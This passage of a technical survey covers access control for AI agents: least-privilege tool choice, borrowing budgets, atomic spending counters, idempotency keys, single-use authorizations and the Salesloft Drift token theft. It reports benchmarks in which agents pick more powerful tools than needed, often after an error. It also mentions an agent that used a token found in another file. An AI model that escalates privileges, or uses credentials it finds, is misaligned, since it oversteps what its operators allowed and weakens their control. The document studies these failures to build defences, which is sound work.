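Even when permissions fit the task, the agent still has a choice of tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents choose a tool with more power than they need. Each of its 544 scenarios has six simulated tools that can complete the task, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones.

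In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record a new manager for an employee. The agent can use the personnel system's normal update tool, which notifies people and keeps a log, or write directly to the employee database, which skips the usual checks.

Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 percent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate, at 64.9 percent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were below 10 percent, and newer models may do better.

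These rates include how agents respond to failure, because the ordinary tools return a temporary error the first time the agent uses them. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The benchmark therefore measures how agents respond to obstacles as much as which tools they prefer. Similarly, the PocketOS agent used a token it had found in another file when it ran into a credential mismatch.

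Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably fix this. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training, and both became much safer on a benchmark of harmful requests. But one chose unnecessarily powerful tools only slightly less often, and the other chose them more often, going from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. This makes sense, because recording a new manager isn't harmful. Training specifically to choose weaker tools worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 percent.

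### Showing the agent what permissions cost

A model can't easily choose the weaker tool if it has no information about which one that is. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with few permissions and borrows more for a limited time. Each loan uses part of a budget that slowly refills, and the agent can compare how much each option would use before it chooses. The owner sets limits that no budget can override.

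One such limit forbids a session from combining untrusted text, private data and a way to change or send something outside. The cost of borrowing rises as a session gets closer to this combination. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the formula is:

```
cost per minute = W / (1 - p)

W = total weight of the borrowed permissions
    (read = 1, write = 3, administer = 9)
p = share of the forbidden combination already present
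```

Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It can already read public issues, which are untrusted text, so one of the three parts is present and `p` is 1/3. Permission to read the code has a weight of 1 and uses 1.5 units of the budget per minute. Permission to read and write has a weight of 4 and adds a second part, so it uses 12 units per minute. Adding private data would raise `p` to 1, and the system would refuse the request whatever the budget.

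In a worked example, an agent reads the code for six minutes, borrows write permission for another six and then returns both. This costs 93 units, including the surcharge. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, which they present as an untested proposal. They leave open whether models would take the costs into account.

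*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested that question on ToolPrivBench with eight models. The researchers added a note to each tool's description that gave its type of permission and a cost from 1 to 10, but the agents were free to ignore these notes. In the example of the new manager, the normal update tool had a cost of 3 and the direct database tool had a cost of 8.

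The notes reduced the rate of unnecessarily powerful choices by as much as half (19.3 percentage points). Notes of the same length about response times had no such effect, so the information about permissions made the difference. On most models, though, the notes mainly delayed these choices. Agents tried all the ordinary tools first and then switched to a powerful one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked.

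Combining the notes with an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent. In nearly half the scenarios, the agent still either failed to finish or used a more powerful tool than necessary. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using the notes in addition to enforcement. Systems such as MiniScope would still restrict the agent to the permissions for its task, and the notes would influence what it does with those permissions.

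The notes also have to be accurate. If the operator of an MCP server could write them, the operator might understate how powerful a tool is. Even people labeling honestly can disagree about which type of permission a tool needs. In a sample of 150 tools, an independent rater's choice matched the test's label for 82 percent.

### Which errors to accept

Dangerous calls are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. This applies Anthropic's measured rates to that invented case:

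| Reviewer | Dangerous calls allowed, out of 10 | Harmless calls blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| A person, at the testers' average rate | 8.6 | Not reported |
| Auto mode, quick stage alone | 0.7 | 849 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 1.7 | 40 |

The comparison is rough because the rates come from different sets of calls. With both stages, about five of every six blocked calls would be harmless. If every blocked call went to a person, that reviewer would usually find nothing wrong and might start approving calls without reading them. Auto mode avoids many of these reviews by letting the agent look for another route first.

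The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the action. If an agent can't label a support ticket, somebody loses a minute, and if it labels the wrong one, somebody can change it back, so an occasional miss is tolerable. But a company might reasonably accept hundreds of false alarms to prevent one mistaken deletion of a production database. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its testers missed most dangerous commands. That review won't be worth much unless people take more care than the testers did with a routine prompt.

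Asking people to approve a permission instead of each call is one way to encourage that care. The agent could ask the employee whether "sort out the missing parcel" means refunding $40 for order 1182, and ordinary code could turn her answer into a permission for that refund alone. She would answer one question in terms she understands, and the agent would ask again only if it needed to do something else. The 39 percent rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people engage more with this kind of question than with individual commands, although it doesn't show how often they would notice a plan that asks for too much.

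## Do permitted calls stay acceptable when they add up?

Suppose the employee confirms a $40 refund for order 1182, and ordinary code turns her answer into a permission. If nothing limits how often the agent may use that permission, every call can pass its check while the shop pays far more than she agreed to. Engineers therefore disagree about which component should track totals, as well as about timing and intent.

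In the refund example, a limit on each call and a limit on the whole task give very different results:

| Refund | Limit of $50 per call | Limit of $40 for the task |
|---|---|---|
| First, $40 | Allowed | Allowed, total now $40 |
| Second, $40 | Allowed | Refused, total would be $80 |
| Third to sixtieth, $40 each | Allowed | Refused |
| Amount paid | $2,400 | $40 |

The task limit caps the loss, but the agent can still refund the wrong order. If it starts with one of the friends' orders, that refund uses up the $40, and the check then blocks the refund for order 1182. The shop needs both a limit on the total and a rule about the order number.

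Somebody also has to choose the total. In *RATION* (2026), a model extracts limits from the user's request, including a maximum for a single call and a maximum for all calls together, which can be a number of calls or a sum. The model isn't allowed to add restrictions that the request doesn't state. A request to refund $40 for one order includes figures the model can use, but "deal with today's complaints" doesn't, so the shop would have to set the total itself.

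### A counter that several workers share

Even a harness that runs one call at a time has to keep the total in durable storage, such as a database. If the total is only in a variable and the harness crashes after the first refund, the variable goes back to zero on restart and the agent can spend the $40 again.

Storage alone isn't enough when calls run in parallel, as they may when a model-written script issues refunds or an agent delegates to others. Suppose two workers share the $40 limit, and each reads the total before either one writes it:

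| Step | Worker A | Worker B | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Reads $0 | $0 |
| 3 | Finds $40 within the limit and sends a refund | | $0 |
| 4 | | Finds $40 within the limit and sends a refund | $0 |
| 5 | Writes $40 | | $40 |
| 6 | | Writes $40 | $40 |

The shop has paid $80, and the record shows $40, so somebody who later inspects the counter will find nothing wrong.

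The remedy is to compare and add in one indivisible step, before sending the refund. In a database, this can be a single statement:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET reserved = reserved + 40
WHERE task = 'task-7'
  AND reserved + 40 <= max_total;
```

The statement changes one row for the first worker, which may then send the refund. The condition is false for the second worker, so the statement changes no rows and that worker has to stop. If the payment processor rejects the first refund, the harness can return the $40 to the budget.

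Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe the same problem when agents delegate. A user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the user gets two items. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared reservation, so that once one agent has reserved the item, the other can't buy another.

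A company could avoid the shared record by dividing the total in advance, for example by giving four agents $50 each out of $200. The agents then couldn't exceed the total, but one of them would have to refuse a $60 refund even if the other three had spent nothing.

### When a request times out

Suppose the processor pays the refund but its response gets lost on the network. The harness can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived. If it retries, the shop may pay twice, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing.

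The $40 should stay reserved in the meantime. Releasing it would let another agent spend money that may already be gone. As Zhou and Zhang point out, canceling the agent's permission blocks a retry without establishing whether the first request went through. The harness has to query the processor to find that out.

An idempotency key makes the retry safe. This is an identifier that the client creates before its first attempt and sends again with every retry:

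```http
POST /refunds
Idempotency-Key: task-7-order-1182

{ "order_id": "1182", "amount_usd": 40 }
```

The processor stores the key with the result, so it can answer a retry with that result instead of paying again. This works only if the processor supports such keys. It also doesn't limit the total refunded, since 60 different refunds would have 60 different keys.

Ordinary programs usually retry by sending the same request again. An agent may instead read the timeout message and make a new plan. It might split the $40 into two refunds of $20, or switch to a tool that issues store credit. If the harness creates a new key for each tool call, the processor will treat these as new requests. Zhou and Zhang argue that established techniques from distributed systems therefore don't solve the problem for agents. A safer harness would create the key from the action the employee approved and reuse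 it even if the model rewrites the call.

Agents repeat requests often enough for this to matter. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, and left the outcome uncertain in four ways. With three repetitions, this made 10,152 runs. The agent requested an equivalent action again in 39.8 percent of them:

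| What made the outcome uncertain | Runs with a repeated request |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgment | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

Every run included such a problem, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. The rates also don't mean the models behaved badly, because retrying after a timeout is often the right thing to do.

### Permissions that run out

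A system can also build the limit into the permission. *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, 2007) presents a design for credentials that work a fixed number of times, such as permission to open a door once. Digital credentials are easy to copy, so without a limit, a client who had paid a hosting service to run one job could present the same proof of payment for several.

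Each consumable credential names a ratifier, a separate party that must consent to every use and that keeps the count. If `#δ` is the number of uses that credential `δ` allows, the system has to guarantee:

```
uses of δ across the whole system ≤ #δ
```

What should count as a use was less obvious. In this system, a requester combines credentials into a logical proof that the policy permits the request, and the party that controls the resource checks the proof. The search for a proof runs into many dead ends, so counting uses during the search would waste most credentials. If uses were counted at the final check, nobody could tell from the proof alone whether it was still valid. Bowers and colleagues instead count them after the proof is complete but before the final check, when the ratifiers confirm that the credentials are still available and mark them as used. If another necessary permission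 turns out to be missing, the system should not mark the credentials as used.

Agents also propose actions that are never completed, so a harness that deducted $40 from the budget each time the model proposed a refund could use up the budget without paying anyone.

Single-use tokens can also fail if the system issues a second one for the same confirmation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user confirms one transfer of $500. The agent receives a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgment gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. The issuer has a record that the first token was spent, but none that connects it to the user's confirmation, so it issues a new token and the bank sends another $500. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, since the confirmed action is repeated even though each token is used only once.

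Their system, CapLease, ties the limit to the user's confirmation instead of to a token. Its record has three parts:

```
authorization = (action, confirmation, b)

action = (user, operation, arguments, target)
b      = number of permitted uses
```

For the $500 transfer, `b` is 1, and the system works in three steps:

1. **Issue.** CapLease looks for a record with the same action and confirmation. If it finds one, it returns that record and adds no new allowance.
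2. **Prepare.** Before anyone contacts the bank, one atomic step marks the use as prepared and creates an idempotency key. If two workers attempt this at once, only one succeeds.
3. **Commit.** The worker sends the transfer with the key. The bank returns a receipt that includes the key, and CapLease marks the use as committed.

If the worker crashes after the second step, its replacement finds the prepared record and tries again with the same key. The limits then follow from each other:

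```
transfers made ≤ uses prepared ≤ uses issued ≤ b
```

The first of these inequalities depends on whether the bank honors the key. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes at different points in 12,000 test schedules and found no duplicate effects when the receiving service honored the key. Duplicates appeared when the service ignored it.

In the agent runs, a system that tracked only tokens issued a new one for all 4,036 repeated requests. CapLease stopped every repetition, as did a second design that kept the same record on a server and gave the worker only a reference to it. The durable record therefore provides the protection, whatever form the token takes. These results mostly follow from the designs, since a system with no record of confirmations can't detect when one is reused. Progent and PACT, the harness checks described earlier, also let through every repetition in a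 related test, but they are meant to decide whether an action is allowed, not how many times.

It is harder to recognize when two calls written differently have the same effect. On 324 such pairs, rules written for each tool reduced the share that escaped detection from 13.9 to 0.9 percent, but someone has to write those rules for every tool that can do harm.

In the refund example, CapLease would allow one refund of order 1182, however many times the planted message led the agent to attempt it. The other 59 refunds are different actions, so each would need its own confirmation. But `b` counts repetitions of one exact action, so an employee who wants to allow up to $500 in refunds today, for whichever orders turn out to deserve them, still needs a running total.

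### Harmless lookups that reveal a secret

An agent that only reads data can also learn more than anyone allowed. Suppose a personnel system does not disclose any individual's pay but answers questions about groups of five or more. An agent asks for the total pay of the eight people in customer support and receives $472,000. It then asks about the seven who joined before this year and receives $410,000. Both questions are within the rules, but the difference between the answers reveals that the newest employee earns $62,000.

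Database researchers call this a tracker attack. Surapani and colleagues use it as an analogy for agents, which routinely combine information from many sources. A personal assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts may infer a relationship that no single source reveals. The analogy is limited because the database research assumed a fixed set of data and statistical questions, so remedies such as adding noise to the answers don't transfer directly to an agent that reads messages and documents.

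A counter helps more against bulk reading than against inference. A support agent might have a limit of 50 customer records per task. The counter has to count records, not calls, because one query can return every customer. This counter would stop an agent from copying the whole customer list, but not from subtracting one pay total from another. An agent with memory could also collect another 50 records in its next task. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, GAAP, that addresses this by keeping a history of disclosures across tasks.

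Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the main unresolved gaps are enforcement at the moment of a tool call and limits on aggregation. They rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. Aggregation had the weakest coverage of the seven. Eight families offered none, and two, information-flow control and provenance tokens, offered partial coverage. The ratings cover only the literature they reviewed, so a suitable mechanism may exist outside it.

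Their requirement concerns the cumulative use of information in relation to a task. Limits on total spending or purchases are easier to enforce, and some systems already do so. According to Zhou and Zhang, Bounded Agents keeps a session's history and budgets so that it can reject forbidden combinations of actions, and ToolFence checks that calls stay within assigned budgets. AWS's temporal policies also evaluate a series of actions. For spending, what remains is largely to get such counters adopted and make them atomic. For information, it isn't clear what to count. Software can track which sources contributed to an answer, but Surapani and colleagues note that this doesn't measure what the answer reveals.

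### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used valid tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. Google, which tracks the thieves as UNC6395, reported the thefts in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The tokens came from Drift, the Salesloft chat product mentioned earlier, but people chose the actions, not Drift's AI model.

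Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. According to Salesloft, as reported in the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens. From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used the tokens to query Salesforce and export records of users, accounts, support cases and sales opportunities, according to CyberInsider. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it was aware of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

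The attackers queried Salesforce with tokens that its customers had approved for Drift, so a check of each token on its own would have found it valid. They didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025).

A daily limit on the number of records each token could export might have slowed the theft or drawn attention to it. The limit would have been hard to set if Drift normally copied large numbers of records, and a patient attacker could have spread the export over more days. Its location would also have mattered, because a counter in Drift's own software would have recorded nothing if the thieves queried Salesforce directly.

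On August 28, Larsen and colleagues added that the theft extended beyond Salesforce to tokens for an email integration, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A limit at Salesforce would not have covered what the group read elsewhere.

### Where to keep the count

The harness, the broker and the service can each keep a counter, but they receive different sets of calls:

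| Location | What the counter can include | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | All of a task's calls that pass through this harness, to any service | Calls from other programs that use the same credential |
| Broker | Every call made through the broker, from any agent and across restarts | Calls with a copied credential or one the broker never held |
| Service | Every action on the account, by any route | Actions at other services, and which task each call belongs to |

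A harness can set a limit for one task because it has the employee's request. It is the natural place to set the limit for a small agent that runs alone. When several harnesses share a credential, each could allow $40 of spending without a record of what the others have spent.

A broker can keep one total across all the harnesses if each one reports which task a call belongs to. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes such a design. As with other brokers, the model never receives the credential. The program that performs the action accepts only signed tokens, and each token includes a maximum cost and a position in a budget ledger. If conditions change so that the action would cost more than that maximum, the program can't use the token to perform it.

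A payment processor can count refunds from every route and update the total in the same step as the payment, which prevents a race between two workers. But it can't apply a $40 limit to the employee's task unless the request identifies the task and the limit. A daily limit on the whole account doesn't need that information, but a shop that normally refunds $3,000 a day would have to set the limit at least that high. On a quiet day, all 60 refunds, totaling $2,400, could then go through.

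The processor's count also leaves out actions at other companies. If the agent gave the customer a refund, store credit and a replacement, each service would record one action, well within any reasonable limit. To allow only one of the three, the shop needs a shared reservation in the harness or broker that is used up by the first remedy the agent chooses.
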